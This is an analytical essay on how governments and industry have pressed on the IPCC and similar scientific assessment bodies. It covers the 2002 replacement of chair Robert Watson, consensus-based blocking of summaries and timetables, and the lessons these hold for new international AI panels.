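# Political pressure on the IPCC and other assessment bodies as precedent for AI panels

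## How assessment bodies work and where governments can press on them

An assessment body is an organisation that reviews published research and reports to governments what researchers know, without doing new research or setting policy. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, founded in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, and scientists write its reports, which influence climate diplomacy. Analysts credit the 2013–14 assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C, according to *Q&A* (Keating, 2026), an explainer for the news site Carbon Brief. For three decades some governments and industries have tried to steer the IPCC, discredit it or leave it.

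Similar bodies now exist for artificial intelligence (AI). The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The members write an annual report. The UN does not review or approve their findings, according to its *FAQ* on the panel. The International AI Safety Report is a separate expert assessment of advanced AI that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and also co-chairs the UN AI panel. Both are young, so evidence on how politics may affect them must come mostly from older bodies.

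### Who runs the IPCC

Governments make the IPCC's major decisions at the plenary, the meeting of all members. There they set budgets and timetables and elect the Bureau, the IPCC's scientific leadership. The Bureau has 34 members: the chair, three vice-chairs, the co-chairs and vice-chairs of three working groups, and two co-chairs of a task force on greenhouse gas inventories. Working Group I covers physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation (limiting climate change). A small technical support unit, usually paid for by a co-chair's government, runs each working group day to day.

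Governments elect the members of the IPCC's Bureau. Under the IPCC's (2022) election rules, only governments can nominate candidates, and each delegation casts one vote by secret ballot. A candidate needs a simple majority of the valid votes. If nobody gets one, the two leading candidates go to a second ballot, and if repeated ballots end in a tie, the delegates draw lots. Every region has a quota of posts, from eight for Europe down to four for South America, and once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop out. IISD's *IPCC elects new chair* describes how, in the 2023 election of the current chair, Jim Skea of the United Kingdom, countries nominated and renominated candidates as each round changed the slate for the next. Money also matters, because at least one co-chair of each working group should come from a country that is ready to host the technical support unit.

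### One report from outline to publication

In each assessment cycle, the three working groups each write one volume, and a synthesis report then combines them. The seventh and current cycle began in July 2023, and governments have agreed to publish its synthesis report in 2029. The IPCC (2013) set out the steps for each volume in its procedures for preparing reports.

Work on a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations (outside bodies that the IPCC has admitted to its sessions) and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the working group's co-chairs and vice-chairs choose among the nominees. The outline then goes to the plenary, where governments decide whether to have a report at all and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. They decide by consensus, which in practice means that no member government maintains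 an objection. Governments can agree on some of these matters but not others. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that delegates agreed on the outlines of all three volumes of the current cycle but failed to agree on when to deliver them.

The next step is choosing authors. Governments, observer organisations and the leaders of the working group nominate candidates. The leaders then make the selection, and may add experts they know from published work. They have to aim for a range of scientific views and regions, a mix of new and experienced authors, and gender balance. Governments do not vote on individual authors, but it is less clear than it should be who has the final say. In a paper prepared by the IPCC (2026) secretariat for a review of the rules in March 2026, the chair reported "genuine confusion" over whether selection belongs to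 each working group's leaders or to the Bureau as a whole. One Bureau member, Malak Nory, saw no contradiction, on the view that the working group selects and the full Bureau reviews and agrees. On that reading, anyone who dislikes an author list can object to it in the Bureau as well as in the working group.

The lead authors write a first draft, which goes to expert reviewers, normally for eight weeks. A second draft goes to experts and governments together for at least eight weeks, and each government sends back one integrated set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who help keep it balanced and complete and cannot be authors or reviewers of the material they oversee. The authors must set out competing views that have significant scientific support. Governments can ask for any change at this stage, but the authors decide how to respond. The IPCC later publishes the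 drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website.

Governments gain much more control at the end, over the summary for policymakers. The working group's co-chairs are responsible for drafting this short version, and governments comment on it in writing. A session of the working group, open to every member government, then goes through it line by line until the delegates agree on the text, a step the IPCC calls approval. Lead authors advise on whether each change still fits the chapters. Because every government could take part in that session, the full plenary cannot reopen the text afterwards and can only note substantial disagreements and formally accept the summary.

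The full chapters, or underlying report, go through a lighter process called acceptance. Governments agree only that the whole gives "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view" of its subject, without negotiating individual sentences, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. The cover of each volume must state that governments accepted it but did not approve it in detail. Readers who want to know what the scientists wrote before diplomats worked on it can therefore look in the chapters.

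The chapters are not completely separate from government approval of the summary. Approval is supposed to certify that the summary is consistent with the chapters, which limits what delegates can put into it. But the rules also allow changes to the chapters after acceptance if they are necessary for consistency with the approved summary. The authors have to list these changes in writing. Saying only that governments "do not edit the chapters" leaves out this rule, which critics of the IPCC have noticed.

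### Consensus on paper and in practice

No government has a formal veto over any of this. The *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013) require members to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus and set out what happens if they fail. If consensus on a procedural question is impossible, the WMO's General Regulations apply. If governments cannot agree on a report, they explain their differing views and can have them recorded, and scientific differences go into the document itself. Skea headed this provision "consensus may not always be possible" in slides posted by ENSSER (2025), a European scientists' network.

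People inside the IPCC still talk as if the fallback did not exist. In the 2026 review of the rules, Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, and the French government stated that there was no mechanism for deciding report timelines. Şiir Kilkiş, another Bureau member, called the lack of any plan for a failed approval session a "void" in the procedures. Saudi Arabia replied that consensus is a red line and that the Bureau should not be advising on it. The most likely explanation is that a vote would provoke a fight over whether the IPCC may vote, which a body that needs its members' goodwill avoids. A determined minority therefore has something close to a veto, even though the principles provide a fallback.

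### Five places to press

The procedure leaves five openings for someone who wants a different result, and they differ in how many allies that person needs.

Governments elect leaders by majority vote. A government that wants to replace a chair or co-chair has to find another candidate and win votes in a secret ballot, so delegations don't have to answer for their choices. A scientist's own government has extra power because, under the rules, other governments are asked to get its consent before nominating that scientist. For years after the election, the winner helps choose authors and is responsible for drafting summaries.

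A single delegation can hold up a sentence in the summary by objecting to its wording. It can soften or remove a finding more easily than it can insert a false one, because the summary has to match the chapters and the authors are in the room. This pressure therefore leads mostly to omissions and vagueness, which are hard for outsiders to see unless they compare drafts.

Governments must also agree on the timetable and budget by consensus, so a delegation can block either without disputing any scientific finding. If a report arrives after the decision it was meant to inform, the delay can be as effective as editing the text. By October 2026, governments had failed at six plenaries in a row to agree on dates for the current cycle's volumes. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that governments agreed on the 2027 budget at a resumed online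 session on 4 December and postponed the discussion of dates until a March meeting in Singapore.

Governments cannot rewrite the chapters, but they can try to persuade the public that the authors are dishonest or careless. So can anyone else, including companies, legislators and campaigners with no seat in the plenary. Real mistakes make this easier. Press coverage of errors in the IPCC's fourth assessment led to an outside review in 2010 and then to new rules on errors and conflicts of interest. These rules still have weaknesses. In the 2026 review, Bureau members complained that it was unclear what happens after an expert declares an interest, and that working groups treated similar cases differently.

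A government can withdraw people and money without anyone's agreement. It can stop paying into the IPCC's trust fund, close a technical support unit, keep its scientists at home or give up its membership. Its leverage depends on how much it was contributing, so large rich countries can do the most harm. A blocked decision can also cause a shortage of money. The October 2026 plenary ended without agreeing a budget for the rest of the cycle, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting called a "serious funding crisis".

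### Involvement and pressure

Much of what governments do in this process is legitimate, and the IPCC would be worth less without it. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a trade-off. Governments take an assessment seriously when it responds to their priorities and reflects their different circumstances, and scientists who work in complete isolation may produce findings that no policymaker can use. But too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, which depends on the freedom to present evidence that governments find uncomfortable. Governments that helped set the questions, commented on the drafts and approved the summary also find it harder to disown the result.

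Political pressure is best defined as the use of power over an assessment body's posts, text, timetable, reputation or resources to change, delay or suppress findings for reasons other than the evidence. A delegate who argues that a sentence in the summary overstates what the chapter shows is doing the job, but one who accepts that the sentence is accurate and blocks it because it is politically awkward at home is applying pressure. The two are hard to tell apart because a delegate applying pressure will usually also claim that the sentence overstates the evidence. Motives are rarely on the record, and a weak scientific objection may still be an honest one.

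Members disagree about how far governments should be involved, even in small matters. Government representatives attend the Bureau's formal meetings. In 2026, two Bureau members, Diana Ürge-Vorsatz and Sonia Seneviratne, proposed that the scientific members also meet informally on their own. Nory insisted that governments must always be present at formal meetings, and Germany agreed that government delegates made a useful contribution. Nory also wanted at least half the members to be present for every approval, because a small group of mostly rich countries could otherwise pass key parts of a report. Such a quorum would make the result more representative, but it would also let governments block approval by staying away.

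The dispute over the IPCC's report dates can be read in opposite ways. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the Least Developed Countries want all three volumes by 2028, in time for the global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of progress. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and let more countries take part. The island states see this as obstruction. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, presents the opposite charge, that fitting the reports to the stocktake would be "politicising" climate science. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and the technical phase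 of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

Of the four schedules before delegates in October 2026, the slowest would finish in July 2029, only nine or ten months after the two fastest. Eight weeks is a short time for a small ministry to review a large scientific volume, so there is some case for a slower schedule. But the Least Developed Countries and the small island states, which have some of the smallest ministries, are asking for the faster schedule. This weakens the argument that small ministries need more time, though it doesn't prove that everyone who makes it is acting in bad faith.

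## Replacing the chair: the 2002 vote against Robert Watson

Robert Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist and chief scientist of the World Bank, had chaired the IPCC for about five years when governments voted him out on 19 April 2002. Until then they had always chosen the chair by consensus. The United States, where he had made much of his career, backed his opponent. Fourteen months before the vote, the oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo that raised the possibility of replacing him. White House papers, the IPCC's official record and observers' accounts partly support the claim, made by campaigners at the time, that the memo led to his removal, but they also show that many governments had their own reasons to want a new chair.

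### The ExxonMobil fax

On 6 February 2001, seventeen days after George W. Bush became president, Randy Randol faxed 18 pages to John Howard at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which coordinates federal environmental policy. Randol was senior environmental adviser in ExxonMobil's Washington office. He sent a four-page memo, *Global Climate Science-Issues for 2001* (Randol, 2001), with supporting material that included newspaper commentary and Senate testimony by the climate scientist John Christy.

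The IPCC was then finishing its third assessment. According to the memo, Al Gore, the outgoing vice-president and Bush's defeated opponent, had "hand picked" Watson, who was pursuing a "personal agenda". The main evidence was a talk at the UN climate conference in The Hague in November 2000, where Watson previewed the assessment before governments had approved it. He had told the audience that his conclusions were consistent with the draft report but not taken from it. The memo also quoted press coverage in which Watson compared US environmental progress unfavourably with China's. Someone with no stake in oil could also have complained that the chair spoke too freely on policy. The question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" came next, in a series of "issues" for the new administration, but replacing Watson was not among the memo's numbered recommendations.

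Those recommendations dealt with the US delegation and the IPCC's schedule. The memo's first aim was to keep "Clinton/Gore proponents" out of any decisions at IPCC meetings. It named three officials to replace: Rosina Bierbaum of the White House science office, Michael MacCracken, who coordinated the US national climate assessment, and Jeffrey Miotke, the diplomat who led the delegation. Christy, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, would become science lead. Richard Lindzen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would join him and immediately review the US comments on the working groups' reports. Both men were IPCC lead authors who doubted the mainstream view of global warming. The memo also suggested borrowing Harlan Watson, a congressional science aide who shared the chair's surname. It proposed that the United States ask to delay the plenary planned for Nairobi in April 2001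 by at least 30 days, and raised the possibility of holding back the synthesis report by at least 45 days.

All three officials left their posts, though not all because of the fax. MacCracken described the departures in a September 2002 letter to the company's directors, which the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, later published as *Michael MacCracken's 2002 letter to the ExxonMobil board of directors*. The administration did not renew Bierbaum's appointment, which did not surprise MacCracken after a change of president. MacCracken's own assignment ended when the national assessment did. He wrote that Miotke, a career diplomat who had only presented his government's official position, was "essentially harassed out of that position". MacCracken was one of the fax's targets and was writing in anger, so his account of Miotke's case needs more support than he gave it.

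The company's other suggestions had mixed results. The attendance list in the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003) shows Harlan Watson, by then at the State Department, leading the US delegation in April 2002. Others were already recommending him for a senior post there when the memo was written, so he might have got the job without ExxonMobil's help. Neither Christy nor Lindzen was on the delegation. The attempt to change the calendar failed. The Nairobi plenary met on time, and governments finished the synthesis report at a session on 24–29 September 2001, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 September 2001* (2001). The memo had given the same dates for the session. Robert Watson remained chair throughout, so the United States did not replace him "now", the possibility raised in the memo.

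ExxonMobil later told the BBC that none of its employees had written the memo, that it had only passed it on, and that it had no official position on who should chair the IPCC (BBC News, *Climate scientist ousted*, 2002). The fax does not show who wrote the memo, but Randol did more than pass it on, since he promised on the cover sheet to call Howard to discuss the recommendations.

### From India's nomination to the ballot

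India put forward Rajendra Pachauri in September 2001, the same month governments decided to elect a new Bureau the following April. Pachauri, an engineer and economist, directed the Tata Energy Research Institute in New Delhi and was already an IPCC vice-chair. Giles (2002) reported that his was the only nomination received by the deadline of 15 March 2002. The United States had not renominated Watson. But Renate Christ, the IPCC's deputy secretary, said that there was no clear procedure for nominations and that the secretariat might accept more until the vote. Watson might not have been a candidate if the deadline had been strict.

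Scientists lobbied for Watson. Ralph Cicerone, who had led a National Academy of Sciences review of the IPCC's findings for the White House in 2001, wrote to the State Department in March. He asked it to keep supporting Watson or, failing that, to choose another atmospheric scientist, arguing that anyone else would weaken the emphasis on science. *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (Revkin, 2002), published in The New York Times on 2 April, quoted the letter and reported that lobbyists for energy companies and carmakers were due to meet senior State Department officials that afternoon to press for Pachauri. The department endorsed Pachauri the same day, stressing in its announcement, *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (U.S. Department of State, 2002), that he would be the first chair from a developing country.

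Other industrialised countries, mainly European ones, then nominated Watson themselves. José Goldemberg of Brazil joined the race in the week of the election. Governments had never had to choose between candidates before, and they spent much of the Geneva session arguing about how to do it. Manfred Treber, who attended for the German environmental group Germanwatch, gives an almost hourly account in *Neuer IPCC-Vorsitzender gewählt*. Watson had invited Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, to lead a nominating committee, and Kenya objected that this would give Europe three seats. A Hungarian delegate solved the problem by giving his seat to Bolin. On the second day, delegates argued over whether the committee could discuss having two co-chairs instead of one chair.

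The British delegation made a late attempt to have Watson and Pachauri share the post as co-chairs, a compromise that Watson thought suitable. Accounts differ on who rejected it. Dickson (2002), writing for the science news site SciDev.Net, attributed the rejection to the United States. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) described a refusal by the United States, Japan and developing countries. John Houghton, a British scientist who had co-chaired Working Group I, told the magazine that the offer was "understandably not attractive" to India, to other developing countries or to Pachauri. Pachauri's supporters thought they had the votes, so they had little reason to share the post.

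By Friday morning the committee had given up on a consensus candidate and put forward all three names. Yuri Izrael, a Russian vice-chair, took over the meeting because Watson was a candidate. Portugal, Germany and the United Kingdom asked for time to consult within their region, but Saudi Arabia opposed a break. Sudan's delegate maintained that voting had already begun, in which case the rules would have barred any interruption. An Argentine delegate threatened to have Izrael removed from the chair unless he ruled on the request. The argument lasted until lunchtime, and delegates voted shortly after three o'clock.

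### How close the vote was

The IPCC recorded 76 votes for Pachauri, 49 for Watson and 7 for Goldemberg, with one invalid ballot. With 132 valid votes, the winner needed 67. *International climate chief voted out* (2002), a news item that drew on Friends of the Earth, gives the result as 57 to 49. The 57 is almost certainly an error, because the official record and the main press reports agree on 76.

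Watson lost to Pachauri by 27 votes. If 14 delegations had switched from Pachauri to him, he would have led by one vote, but his 63 votes would still have been short of a majority. The two would then have faced each other in a second ballot, where Goldemberg's seven supporters would have decided the result. The table shows the effect of different numbers of switches, assuming that everyone else voted the same way in both rounds.

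| Votes moved from Pachauri to Watson | Watson | Pachauri | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 76 | Pachauri wins (the actual result) |
| 10 | 59 | 66 | Second ballot, in which Watson can at best tie |
| 11 | 60 | 65 | Second ballot, in which Watson needs all seven Goldemberg votes |
| 14 | 63 | 62 | Second ballot, in which Watson needs four of the seven |
| 18 | 67 | 58 | Watson wins outright |

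The United States could therefore have changed the result only by moving at least ten votes other than its own, and probably more. Low turnout does not explain the defeat either. The session had accepted the credentials of 146 countries and handed out 133 voting slips. Even if the other 13 countries had all voted for Watson, he would have had 62 votes to Pachauri's 76.

### Why Watson lost

The US government's decision to drop Watson and the majority's decision to elect Pachauri need separate explanations. The evidence of industry influence is much stronger for the US decision.

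Revkin's sources for the administration's move were "several government officials", who described a year of urging by energy lobbyists. Besides ExxonMobil, lobbyists for coal companies, electric utilities and carmakers also called for Watson's replacement that week, according to *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that obtained the fax under the Freedom of Information Act. White House officials told Revkin that the fax had no bearing on their decisions about the IPCC. They had an obvious reason to deny any influence, but no later document in the public record connects the fax to the decision.

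The afternoon meeting with lobbyists can't have been the reason the administration abandoned Watson, because Revkin had already reported the decision not to renominate him in that morning's paper. A State Department official had also told Revkin the night before that the administration was leaning towards Pachauri. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002), the group's second statement, issued on the day of the vote, nevertheless places the decision "immediately following" the talks with lobbyists. The meeting may have confirmed the endorsement of Pachauri, but if lobbying was the reason for abandoning Watson, it was the lobbying of the previous year.

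Delegates who attended the session gave Physics Today three other reasons for the US vote. It helped relations with India, and it let the United States present itself as a supporter of developing countries. Most important, in their view, the IPCC would have less influence in American politics without an American chair. Harlan Watson gave a more flattering explanation in CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*. He said the United States was supporting Pachauri rather than opposing Robert Watson, and that it was time to give developing countries a chance.

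Most of these motives are compatible. The administration had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, in early 2001. It had little reason to support a chair who had worked in Clinton's White House and publicly pressed for action. Elliot Diringer of the Pew Center, a climate policy group, found the decision unsurprising for that reason. The administration might well have dropped Watson even without Randol's fax. Industry lobbying probably strengthened an existing preference and gave officials a reason to act on it. Although his government had supported Watson, the British minister Lord Whitty was similarly cautious when he answered questions in Parliament on 25 April. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, he accepted that the oil companies had objected strongly to Watson and had told the White House so, but he could not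 say whether this was crucial.

Whitty thought the majority "probably reflected" the wish for a chair from a developing country. Europeans and Americans had held the post since 1988. Developing countries also complained that rich countries had not delivered the money they owed for climate science in the South, which even Watson's supporters at Friends of the Earth acknowledged. India had nominated Pachauri more than six months before the United States endorsed him, so his candidacy did not originate in Washington. Pachauri said he learnt of the endorsement from the media. At a reception the evening before the vote, Treber heard that most of Africa would support Pachauri.

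*April 19, 2002* (2022), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, quotes a Guardian report in which diplomats described a behind-the-scenes US effort to turn developing countries against Watson. NRDC alleged that lobbyists for ExxonMobil, the electricity company Southern Company and others worked with oil-exporting countries in Geneva to assemble the majority. The attendance list provides limited support for this allegation. It includes Donald Pearlman of the Climate Council, a Washington lobby group for fossil-fuel interests, and Robert Gehri, who attended through the same group and gave a Southern Company email address. Saudi Arabia sent seven delegates, two of them with email addresses at the state oil company. The list shows that these people attended, but not what they said or whether it changed any votes.

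How each country voted will probably never be known, because the ballot was secret and officials destroyed the slips after the count. The documents show that an oil company raised the idea of replacing Watson, that lobbyists pressed the administration to do it, and that the administration then supported Pachauri, but they don't prove that the company's request caused the US decision or that US support gave Pachauri his winning margin. The most plausible reading is that Watson was likely to get a second term until the United States withdrew its support, which opened a contest that developing countries had enough votes and reason to win. Watson accepted the result as democratic, telling the BBC that a majority of countries "thought it was time for a change".

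### The assessments before and after

If the purpose of replacing Watson was to soften the science, it failed on the most important finding. In 2001, under Watson, the IPCC found "new and stronger evidence" that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It rated this conclusion "likely", meaning a 66 to 90% chance. In 2007, under Pachauri, it raised the rating to "very likely", or above 90%, for the conclusion that human greenhouse gas emissions had caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. Governments that had voted for Pachauri, including the United States, approved the stronger wording.

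This comparison shows that a hostile government did not get a weaker headline finding by changing the chair. It cannot show that the change had no effect, because the evidence also grew in those six years and nobody knows what a report under Watson would have contained. The chair also has limited control over this finding, which is Working Group I's responsibility. On the day it endorsed Pachauri, the U.S. Department of State nominated Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist famous for her work on the Antarctic ozone hole, as that group's co-chair. She led the group through the 2007 assessment. The United States also continued to fund a technical support unit, as the IPCC (2002) announced after the election. A government that wanted to corrupt the physical science is unlikely to have chosen Solomon, so her nomination fits better with the explanation that Washington wanted a less prominent American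 voice at the top of the IPCC.

Any loss from Watson's departure is more likely to be in the details of the summaries than in their headlines. According to Treber, Watson was exceptionally good at offering alternative wording on the spot when Saudi Arabia and other defenders of oil interests objected, which largely kept them from watering down the text further. A less skilful chair might concede small qualifications and omissions that leave the headlines unchanged. Testing this would require comparing drafts with approved summaries across both assessments, because the ratings for one finding would not show such changes.

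Pachauri was also a poor choice for anyone who wanted a quiet IPCC. He had given scientific advice for Gore's book *Earth in the Balance*, and he told Physics Today that the world needed to go "far beyond" the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol. Before the vote, he had argued in *Climate change* (2002), a statement on the website of his institute, TERI, that the IPCC should pay more attention to regional impacts and to the economics of cutting emissions and adapting. These priorities suited developing countries and did not require playing down the problem. But TERI hosted the IPCC's website, and delegates at the session that elected him were already concerned that this could look like a conflict of interest, years before critics brought broader charges of that kind against him. Watson remained active in UN science and later co-chaired the UN's Global Environment Outlook.

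### Written rules for the next election

The dispute slowly led to a reform. The IPCC had run the 2002 election under the WMO's General Regulations, and many delegations complained that the rules were unclear. They did not know whether the IPCC could have two co-chairs, whether to elect the chair before the rest of the Bureau, what a nominating committee could do, or whether there should be term limits. The plenary therefore decided at the same session that the chair should propose written election rules well before the next vote.

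The background note to the IPCC's *Revised Draft Rules and Procedures* (2005) describes how the rules were drafted. A small group under Richard Odingo of Kenya, a vice-chair, wrote a first proposal. Most delegations thought it needed more work, so the plenary set up a larger group under Odingo and David Warrilow, who had led the British delegation in 2002. Its core members came from twelve countries, including the United States, China, Brazil and Iran. The group sent a text to governments in June 2004, revised it that autumn and again in 2005, and submitted the new draft to the plenary in Montreal that September. Governments adopted the rules at their next session, in Mauritius in April 2006, four years after the vote against Watson.

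The 2005 draft resolved most of the questions from Geneva. Governments would elect a single chair before the rest of the Bureau. The voting method stayed largely the same. The secretariat would invite nominations at least six months before an election, and governments would submit names up to a month before it. But they could still nominate someone orally at the session, so the written deadline was no firmer than the one the United States had let pass in 2002.

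The draft would have made it harder to nominate a chair who had lost his own government's support, the point that had mattered most to Watson. A government that wanted to nominate another country's citizen would have needed the endorsement of most members of that citizen's region. For an American, this meant a majority of North America, Central America and the Caribbean, which Watson's European supporters might not have won unless Britain could have nominated him as its own citizen. The current rules instead require the consent of the candidate's own government. Both versions give a government that wants to get rid of a scientist more power than the United States had under the vague procedure of 2002.

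Contested elections have since become normal. In 2015, in the first contest for the chair since Watson's defeat, six candidates stood and Hoesung Lee of South Korea beat Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium by 78 votes to 56 in a second ballot, according to SCNAT's *IPCC elects Hoesung Lee as Chair*. Climate Home News' *South Korea's Hoesung Lee wins top UN climate science job* reported that the organisers had to abandon a new electronic voting system and return to paper, which delayed the ballot by three hours. Delegates no longer had to improvise the procedure, however. The 2005 draft contained nothing on lobbying by companies or on what governments may offer each other for a vote, and it kept the practice of destroying the voting slips after the count.

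## Using consensus rules: disputes over wording, timetable and budget

Replacing a chair takes a majority vote, but a single government that keeps objecting can hold up the wording of a summary, the dates of reports or the budget. It can do so because other governments have avoided using the written rules for what to do when consensus fails.

An objection's power depends on what happens if nobody gives way. When delegates can't agree on a sentence in a summary, they usually drop it. A government that dislikes the sentence can therefore wait, while those who want to keep it have to accept a vaguer version or lose the point. Waiting also helps governments that oppose an early timetable, because every month without a decision makes an early date harder to meet. Objectors have more reason to settle a budget dispute, because without a budget all of the IPCC's work stops, including the parts they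 value.

An objection has much less effect when no decision is needed. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) gives an example from the plenary in Bangkok. Saudi Arabia, supported by India, wanted Working Group I to delete from its progress report an annex describing a workshop on tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly or irreversibly. Saudi Arabia objected that the plenary had never approved the workshop and that the concept of tipping points had scientific flaws. Belgium and France opposed the deletion. Governments do not approve progress reports, so when Saudi Arabia refused to let the plenary "take note" of this one, Skea moved on to the next item.

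Delegates in Bangkok also argued about how the official minutes should record disagreement. Germany and France wanted the minutes to identify who had said what. Saudi Arabia opposed any count of speakers because every member's view has equal weight, and India added that under consensus it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. India described the rule correctly, but minutes without names or numbers also hide how few governments may be delaying the others. The plenary could not agree on this either and postponed the minutes of three earlier sessions.

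Saudi Arabia wanted to require consensus for procedural decisions as well, which the Netherlands opposed. The existing rules most clearly allow a vote on procedural questions, so the change would remove the main way to overrule a determined objector.

### Cuts to the 2014 mitigation summary

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's volume for the fifth assessment. They removed figures from the draft that divided emissions among countries by income, using the World Bank's four groups. The 1992 UN climate convention instead has a fixed list of industrialised countries, which have heavier duties than the rest. China, by then the largest emitter, was not on that list but was in the World Bank's upper-middle-income group, where emissions were growing fast. Governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several large developing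 countries saw the figures as a step towards new obligations for them.

The material remained in the chapters and in the technical summary, a longer digest that governments do not approve line by line. Comparing these with the approved summary shows what it omits.

| Subject | Approved summary | Chapters and technical summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who emits | World total of 49 billion tonnes in 2010, divided by gas and economic sector | Also divided by income group, with median emissions per person of about 13 tonnes in high-income countries and 1.4 in low-income ones |
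| Trade | No finding | A growing share of emissions in poorer countries comes from making goods for export, notably to rich ones |
| The Kyoto Protocol | It offers lessons on participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness | It had limited effect on world emissions, because some countries never ratified it, some missed their targets and it covered only part of the world economy |

Delegates removed most of what could be used to compare the responsibility of one group of countries with that of another, though nothing in the middle column is false. The cuts did not consistently favour one side. The deleted finding on trade would have helped developing countries argue that consumers elsewhere share responsibility for their emissions.

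Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, described the session in an open letter to the working group's co-chairs, *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). By his account, delegates deleted almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and one or two countries could sometimes get a sentence removed. He did not blame the delegates, who were protecting their governments' positions in the climate negotiations, but he thought the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. Stavins was complaining about cuts to his own subject, but the published texts support him on the Kyoto Protocol, where a finding that the protocol had achieved little became a statement that it offers lessons.

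Other IPCC authors disagreed about whether the income figures were neutral science. Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi, in *Getting serious about categorizing countries* (2014), regretted the deletion of the figures and wanted better ways to group countries. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha replied in *Political implications of data presentation* (2014) that any grouping has political consequences, which authors should anticipate before the approval session. On this view, the delegates' objection to the World Bank's categories had merit, even if deleting the figures was a crude response.

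### Whether approval usually weakens summaries

Berlin was an exception. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts with approved texts over several assessments and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53%. They shrank only when the material was highly sensitive politically and delegates failed to agree. The researchers also followed one summary through every stage and found that its authors had made most of the changes before the session opened, mainly for clarity and rigour. Changes during the session more often added examples, policy relevance or nuances of expert judgement.

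This is good evidence against the idea that governments routinely remove much of the summaries' content. It is weaker evidence that they do no harm, because a text can grow by a third and still lose its most important comparison. A study of drafts also cannot detect what authors left out because they expected a dispute. Several of the researchers had helped to run Working Group II, so they knew the process from the inside but had a stake in its reputation. Together with the Berlin texts, their results suggest that the damage is concentrated in a few subjects, especially who is responsible for emissions and how well existing agreements work.

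### The Global Environment Outlook of 2025

The UN Environment Programme's Global Environment Outlook is a periodic assessment of climate, nature, pollution and land. Governments agreed on a summary for the sixth edition in 2019. They met in Nairobi in October 2025 to agree on one for the seventh, but failed because neither they nor the authors would give way. That December, the programme published the full report, by 287 scientists from 82 countries, without a government-negotiated summary.

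Robert Watson, whom governments had voted out as IPCC chair in 2002, co-chaired the report. He told BBC News that a small number of countries had "hijacked" the process. He said the United States stayed away from the meeting until the end, then joined by teleconference to say it could not agree with most of the report. Its objections covered climate change, biodiversity, fossil fuels, plastics and subsidies.

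Watson is hardly a neutral witness, and a government that rejects a summary under a consensus rule is exercising a right. "Hijacked" better describes the effect, since most of the governments present lost a document because a few would not accept it. The scientists could probably have saved the summary by cutting the passages on fossil fuels and plastics, much as the scientists in Berlin got theirs approved without the income figures. They kept their findings intact instead, but no government has endorsed those findings line by line, which makes them easier for ministers to ignore. The failure was at least visible, because newspapers around the world covered the missing summary, whereas few readers of the 2014 text would notice the omission.

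### Six sessions without a timetable

Work on the IPCC's seventh assessment began in July 2023. Governments met in Istanbul in January 2024 but failed to agree on dates for its three main volumes. They failed again in Sofia that summer, in Hangzhou in February 2025, in Lima that October, and in Bangkok and Addis Ababa in 2026. In the six earlier cycles, they had taken between seven months and just under two years to settle the timetable, according to dates compiled by Carbon Brief. By December 2026, they had spent almost three and a half years on the timetable for the seventh.

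The main dispute is over whether all three volumes should be ready for the second global stocktake, which ends at the UN climate summit in November 2028. The working groups' co-chairs had planned to finish in summer 2028. The Hangzhou meeting ended more than 30 hours late without a decision on the timetable. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported that some delegations had left by then and took no part in the final decisions. At the Lima meeting, the co-chairs offered longer review periods and moved the last volume to September 2028. Both sides remained entrenched, and by then delegates were also fighting over "once-routine" issues.

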